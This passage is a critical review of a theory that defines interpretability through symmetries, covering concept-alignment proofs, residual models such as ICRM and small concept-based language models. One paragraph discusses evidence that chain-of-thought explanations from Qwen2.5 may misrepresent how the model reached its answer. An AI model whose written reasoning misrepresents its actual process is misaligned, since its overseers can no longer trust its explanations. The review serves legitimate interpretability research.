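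θ = Dᵀ(DDᵀ + εI)⁻¹1,

where ε is a small constant and the final 1 is a vector of ones. The aim is that every difference in D raises the score by about 1.

Their proof that this preserves the user's ranking assumes that no row of D is a combination of the others. That already fails for three fully ranked objects, because the step from the lowest to the highest is the sum of the two smaller steps. Ridge regression may still get the order right in such cases, but it doesn't always. Here are four invented objects, which the user ranks by their first coordinate, with the ridge scores for a very small ε:

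| Object | User's rank | Ridge score |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | 1 | −0.22 |
| (1, −1) | 2 | 0.28 |
| (2, 0) | 3 | 0.11 |
| (20, 0) | 4 | 1.10 |

The third object scores below the second, although the simple map c(z) = z₁ ranks all four correctly. This happens because the regression fits every step to a target of 1, even the very large ones, while the symmetry doesn't require equal steps. Requiring each step to be at least 1 would have excluded the ridge solution and allowed the correct map. So ridge regression does not follow from the alignment symmetry, and it can break the symmetry even on the data used to fit it. The symmetry doesn't require a linear map either.

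They also ran a controlled test with random concept scores for points on a line. A plain network reproduced the scores most accurately but put the most pairs in the wrong order. Adding C₁ to the loss reduced the reversals, and building alignment into the architecture left the fewest. This is good evidence that a low numerical error doesn't guarantee the right ranking. But the test counted only pairs the researchers had observed, and the proof covers only training pairs, so neither supports their broader conclusion that built-in symmetries hold for every possible input. They acknowledge elsewhere that none of the models they compare builds in alignment, and that doing so efficiently at scale is an open question.

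### An output that depends only on concepts

Turning an apple upside down doesn't change its roundness or size. If those are the only concepts, the output shouldn't change either. The dependence symmetry generalises this by requiring that f(g·z) = f(z) whenever a transformation g leaves every concept c unchanged, so that c(g·z) = c(z).

The constraint compares gradients:

C₂ = 1 − ‖Q_cᵀQ_f‖² / rank(∇f).

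The columns of Q_c are perpendicular unit vectors that span the directions in which the concepts change, and the columns of Q_f do the same for the outputs. C₂ is 0 if the outputs change only in directions that also change some concept, and 1 if the two sets of directions are perpendicular. For example, suppose the only concept is z₁ and the output is 3z₁ + 4z₂. The unit vectors are (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), their dot product is 0.6, and C₂ is 1 − 0.6² = 0.64.

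The matching architecture computes the concepts first and the output from them alone:

f(z) = φ(c₁(z), …, c_l(z)).

This is the strongest step in the theory. If the symmetry holds for all transformations, any two inputs with the same concepts must have the same output, so the output is a function of the concepts. Concept bottleneck models already have this form.

The gradient test is weaker than the symmetry. If the concept is z² and the output is z, any small change in z alters both, so C₂ is zero everywhere except at z = 0. But the inputs 1 and −1 have the same concept value and different outputs. The test also becomes easier to pass as more concepts are added. With two inputs, the gradients of any two concepts span the whole plane if they are not parallel, and C₂ is then zero for every model.

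In a controlled test on a plane, Barbiero and colleagues used the loss to impose C₂ at a single point, (0.7, 0.8). After about 1,000 passes through the data, the gradients lined up at that point but not across the rest of the plane. With C₂ built into the model, they lined up everywhere. The difference is real, but the loss-based version had little chance of matching this because the constraint was imposed at only one point.

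Even when all three symmetries hold exactly, information can leak through the concept scores. Suppose a user gives an apple and an orange a roundness score of 1 and a banana 0, while the model gives them 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1. The model's scores have the same order as the user's wherever the user sees a difference, so alignment holds. Suppose also that the output is 10c − 8.5, where c is the model's roundness score. The output is linear and depends on only one concept, but it is positive only for the apple. The roundness score also carries information that separates apples from oranges, so a user who considers them equally round can't predict the result.

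In 2025, Barbiero and colleagues described leakage between concepts as always undesirable. In their later language-model experiments, they trained the part that predicts words on annotated concepts rather than predicted ones, partly to prevent leakage. The symmetries themselves allow leakage, but also requiring the model to give equal scores wherever the user does would rule it out.

### The linear case

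For tractability, the theory has to describe the functions a user can follow. Barbiero and colleagues write the model as f(c, u), where u stands for whatever the concepts leave out, and hold u fixed. They then describe a class of functions by a transformation that leaves its members unchanged. For linear functions, the transformation replaces the value at c by the average of the values on either side:

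½[f(c + δ) + f(c − δ)] = f(c) for every δ.

The function f(c) = c passes, because the average of c + δ and c − δ is c, but f(c) = c² fails, because the average of (c + δ)² and (c − δ)² is c² + δ².

Nobody can check infinitely many values of δ, so the next step is to make δ very small. By Taylor's theorem, the average on the left equals

f(c) + ½δ²f″(c) + smaller terms.

This can equal f(c) for every small δ only if f″(c) = 0. If that holds for all c, integrating twice gives

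f(c) = θ₁c + θ₀.

The constraint C₃ is therefore the size of the second derivative, and the architecture is a straight line with a learned slope and intercept. With several concepts, all the second derivatives must be zero, and the model is a weighted sum plus a constant. If the output may also depend on u, the slope and intercept can vary with u, for example one line for red apples and another for green ones. The dependence symmetry rules this out, so the slope and intercept are constants.

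Each step is valid, but the derivation assumes linearity from the start, because the averaging transformation was chosen for leaving only linear functions unchanged. Other transformations give other classes. Requiring f(−c) = f(c) gives even functions, and requiring constant values within regions the user has drawn gives models like decision trees. According to the paper, transformations can characterise any class of functions. That is true, since for any class we can define a transformation that leaves its members unchanged and alters everything else, but it weakens the derivation. The symmetry excludes nothing until somebody has answered the difficult question of which functions the user can follow.

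The symmetry also doesn't measure how much effort it takes to understand a model. The paper's example of an intractable model is a rule with a thousand conditions, but a weighted sum of a thousand concepts has zero second derivatives, just like a weighted sum of two. Another class in the paper contains the functions that ignore one particular concept, including enormous neural networks applied to all the others.

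A controlled test fitted a curve to noisy data from a polynomial while raising the weight on C₃ from 0.00001 to 10. The curve became steadily straighter, as expected. Developers can use the weight to control complexity, at least in the sense of curvature.

### How much the physics contributes

The paper defines a symmetry as a group of transformations. A group must include the transformation that does nothing, and every member must have an inverse that undoes it. The transformations that enlarge an object satisfy neither requirement, and averaging a function can't in general be undone. The derivations above don't need groups, but some of the most powerful results that Barbiero and colleagues hope to inherit from geometry and physics do, such as Emmy Noether's theorem linking symmetries to conserved quantities.

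In their one worked attempt to use mechanics, they treat the training loss as potential energy and derive how the model's parameters should move. The result is gradient descent with a momentum coefficient of 1, which is motion without friction. For the loss ½θ² and a learning rate of 1, a parameter that starts at rest at θ = 1 moves through 0, −1, −1, 0, 1, 1 and then repeats, so it never settles at the minimum, 0. They trained their language models with AdamW, a standard training algorithm.

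### Adding a residual

Concepts rarely contain everything that helps a prediction. With Y for the target, Z for the input, C for the concepts and Ŷ for the interpretable model's prediction,

I(Y; Ŷ) ≤ I(Y; C) ≤ I(Y; Z).

Each quantity is the information that the second variable carries about Y. A model that obeys the dependence symmetry loses whatever the concepts miss. To recover it, Barbiero and colleagues add a second component r, called a residual, to the interpretable part F:

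f(z) = F(c(z)) + r(z).

They place two conditions on the residual. Isolation means that the residual doesn't affect how F learns. F trains on its own loss, and the residual learns to correct F's output without sending any training signal back. Otherwise, a residual that uses an easy cue, such as an apple's texture, could fit the target so quickly that F stops learning. Consistency means that changing a concept by hand changes the full model's score and F's score by exactly the same amount.

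They conclude from this that full expressivity and the interpretability symmetries can coexist in the same model, and that the trade-off with accuracy is an artefact of model design. But their own inequality implies that no single model can have both properties when the concepts are incomplete. For example, two objects can be equally round and equally small but differ in texture. F treats them identically and r does not, so the full model violates the dependence symmetry. The model would obey it only if r relied on the concepts alone, in which case r would recover no missing information.

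By this reasoning, the paper says, most earlier models break the dependence symmetry because they add a residual. Yet it says that its own residual model, ICRM, satisfies the symmetry. This is true of F, which anyone can recover by switching off the residual, but F alone doesn't match the full model's accuracy.

The design does make the concepts' contribution separate and known. If setting roundness to zero lowers F's log-odds by 0.5, then under consistency the full model's log-odds also fall by 0.5, and someone steering the model can rely on that. The effect on the probability still depends on the residual. The probability falls from 0.50 to 0.38 if the log-odds were 0, but only from 0.98 to 0.97 if the residual had raised them to 4. When the residual reverses a decision, the concepts don't explain why.

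### Tests on existing models

Barbiero and colleagues also used their constraints to examine models that other groups had trained. To test alignment, they made copies of one handwritten digit with increasing amounts of red. They used CLIP, which scores how well a picture matches a text, to score each copy against the word "red". They showed Moondream2 and Qwen2, which answer questions about pictures, two copies side by side, asked which was redder, and took the majority of three answers. The three models disagreed with one another in most cases, and their orderings differed considerably from the true one. Moondream2 and Qwen2 could also change their answer when the two pictures were swapped.

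For Moondream2, the researchers then ranked the test images without asking the model to compare them. They used the model's internal representations to match each test image to the most similar reference image, then ranked the test images by the known redness of their matches. The ranking was perfect, which shows that the model's image encoder distinguishes shades of red and that the failure probably arises later, when the model compares two images and answers. This repair is limited in generality because the researchers supplied reference images already in the right order and tested only one concept on variations of one image.

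The second experiment concerned chain-of-thought explanations, the reasoning a language model writes out along with its answer. The researchers prompted Qwen2.5 repeatedly and used C₂ to test whether the prediction changed only in directions that also changed the explanation. The violation was consistently above 0.8, out of a maximum of 1. They concluded that the information behind the next token (a word or part of a word) is largely independent of the explanation.

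That reading needs a comparison with an explanation that the answer plainly depends on, such as a sum worked out line by line. Unrelated directions do produce a high score (100 random directions in a space of 1,000 dimensions would score about 0.9), but without that comparison we can't tell how low the score goes when a model uses its reasoning. If the reasoning comes first, the model also reads that text when it produces the answer, so altering the text would directly test whether the answer depends on it. The result agrees with earlier evidence that written reasoning can misrepresent how a model reached its answer, but it only weakly supports the paper's blunter claim that such explanations "are not interpretable".

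The third subject was Steerling-8B, a language model from Guide Labs with about 33,000 concepts that its developers defined through labelled data and another 101,000 that it learned without labels. The researchers left out the unlabelled concepts, kept only the K most active labelled ones, and measured C₂ as K grew. The violation fell below 0.1 at about 500 concepts, or 1.5 per cent of the labelled ones. Predictions therefore seem to depend on a small share of the labelled concepts, a more encouraging result than the one for written reasoning. The test doesn't show how far the complete model relies on the 101,000 unlabelled concepts. The 500 are also the most active concepts for a given input, so another text may involve a different 500.

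The paper acknowledges that even 500 concepts are hard for a person to inspect. It also reports a test with all but the top 16 switched off. The violation fell to practically zero once the measure included all 16, which was inevitable because the output could not depend on anything else. Predictions got worse, and the paper doesn't recommend this for practical use.

### Small language models with 623 concepts

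The claim about accuracy rests mainly on five small language models that Barbiero and colleagues trained from scratch on text based on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories. All five share a four-layer design and a vocabulary of 2,000 tokens, and each was trained for 5,000 steps. Four of them predict 623 concepts and then compute the next token from those concepts with a linear layer, and three of these four add a residual.

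Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. It is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among, so lower is better.

| Model | Residual | Parameters (millions) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opaque model | No concepts | 4.21 | Reference value |
| Concept bottleneck | None | 4.92 | More than ten times the reference |
| CRM | Unrestricted | 9.78 | Within a small factor of the reference |
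| Steerling-like | Trained to avoid information about concepts | 6.07 | Within a small factor of the reference |
| ICRM | Isolated from the interpretable part | 6.02 | Lowest of the four concept models |

With its residual switched off, ICRM has about the same perplexity as the concept bottleneck. This undercuts the paper's claim that such models match opaque ones "without making any compromise on interpretability". ICRM predicts text well only in the version that breaks the dependence symmetry, and the version that obeys it has more than ten times the perplexity. Even then, residuals close only "most" of the gap, according to the detailed results, and ICRM has 43 per cent more parameters than the opaque model. The experiment clearly demonstrates the trade-off for these 623 concepts. A richer vocabulary might reduce it, but would also be harder to follow.

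Tractability is doubtful for the same reason. The linear layer between 623 concepts and 2,000 tokens satisfies the symmetry because it is linear, but it has more than 1.2 million weights, too many for anyone with limited time to work through. The paper describes 500 concepts as too many to inspect directly.

The results on control are better. Intervening on a concept changed the next-token probabilities only about a third as much in CRM as in the concept bottleneck. In ICRM the effect was about twice as large as in CRM, and it was the same with the residual on or off. Activating a group of related concepts more than doubled the probability of the associated words in both ICRM and the concept bottleneck. So isolating the residual and training it for consistency keeps the concepts useful as controls, which is a practical benefit even if the full model isn't interpretable in the paper's sense.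 The Steerling-like model had the weakest average effect but the sharpest contrast between suppressing and activating a group. Its interventions enter the network earlier, so the comparison with the other models isn't exact.

All four concept models predicted the concepts accurately on new text, as measured by the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a text with the concept scores higher than a text without it. This measure suits the alignment symmetry well because both concern order. But the concept labels came from an automatic procedure, and the experiment with shades of red had led the same researchers to warn against relying on pre-trained models for such labels. The high scores show that the concept models agree with the labelling procedure, but don't establish that they agree with a human reader.

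### Why most post-hoc methods fail the comparison

Barbiero and colleagues grade dozens of methods on the three symmetries, on expressivity, and on the isolation and consistency of any residual. LIME, SHAP, circuits, sparse autoencoders and causal abstraction fail all three symmetries. None of the methods they class as mechanistic interpretability gets credit for dependence or tractability, though a few, including probing and causal scrubbing, get partial credit for alignment. ICRM and Steerling address every criterion, but Steerling relies on its training objective for isolation, which ICRM builds into its architecture.

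For post-hoc methods, this outcome follows from the definitions. The symmetries are properties of the function the model computes, and a post-hoc method doesn't change that function, so no explanation of an ordinary network could pass, however accurate it was. The paper gives essentially this reason, noting that the analysed model can still use any information in its activations. The grades confirm that post-hoc methods don't constrain models, which no one had claimed they do, but they don't measure whether an explanation is correct or useful.

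Barbiero and colleagues have changed their definition of interpretability since 2025, and the earlier one would have supported a more favorable verdict. Under that definition, inference equivariance, a network is interpretable if some translation lets a user predict it, however the user finds that translation. They said that any function is interpretable in principle, and they listed probes and sparse autoencoders among the ways to find a translation after training. This January, they put sparse autoencoders under "disqualified approaches" because the computation that follows the extracted concepts has no structure a user could rely on. They also disqualified feature attribution because it works in the original input space, with no guarantee that a smaller set of variables suffices for the prediction.

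The grades for older models depend on an assumption about the data. Linear regression fails all three symmetries, including tractability, even though linear functions are the theory's own worked example. The stated reason is that its inputs may not be human concepts, which is fair for pixels. But a lender's table of incomes, debts and ages already consists of human concepts, and a regression on it satisfies all three symmetries for a user who thinks in weighted sums.

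The comparison is more informative for models with explicit concepts, where every criterion applies. It shows, for example, that earlier researchers had built models with isolated residuals without considering consistency, and that many models gain flexibility but lose the link between concepts and output. A developer choosing among such designs could use the comparison as a checklist, though the full ICRM doesn't deserve its mark for dependence.

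### Whether a universal definition is possible

In a 2023 textbook, Kevin Murphy wrote that interpretability has no universal mathematical definition and never will have one. Barbiero and colleagues reply that this describes the present state of the field, and that a small set of principles can generate the many properties researchers have listed, such as sparsity and modularity. Murphy is doubtful partly because interpretability varies so much with the user and the task. Barbiero and colleagues argue that the mathematics can stay general while the user varies, because three of their four symmetries refer explicitly to a human user.

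They concede much of the point in this reply. Only a form with blanks for the vocabulary and the class of functions stays the same across users, and two people who fill in the blanks differently get different definitions. In 2025 they had called their own definition "not universal", and in June they described the theory as a template for constructing theories of interpretability. A template can still be useful, because people who use it have to state their assumptions about the user, which most papers on interpretability leave out.

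They consider two other objections. The first is that symmetries might not capture everything, and they answer that researchers can add more. This keeps the framework open to correction, but it also means that a missing property could never count against it. The second is that the mathematics is unfamiliar. They answer that each symmetry has an intuitive reading, and the examples with apples and digits support this.

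Barbiero and colleagues say that choosing premises calls for user studies, while checking whether a model satisfies them calls for mathematics and measurement. This is a good distinction, but so far they have done only the second kind of work, and none of their experiments involved people trying to understand a model.

The proposers don't know whether their premises and symmetries cover all of interpretability. They would like to automate the derivation of constraints and architectures, and to find constraints that take less computation. The consequences of the links with geometry and physics also remain largely unexplored. The proposers ran all the experiments reported here themselves, but they have published code for the tests on existing models and for the small language models, so other groups can repeat the experiments.
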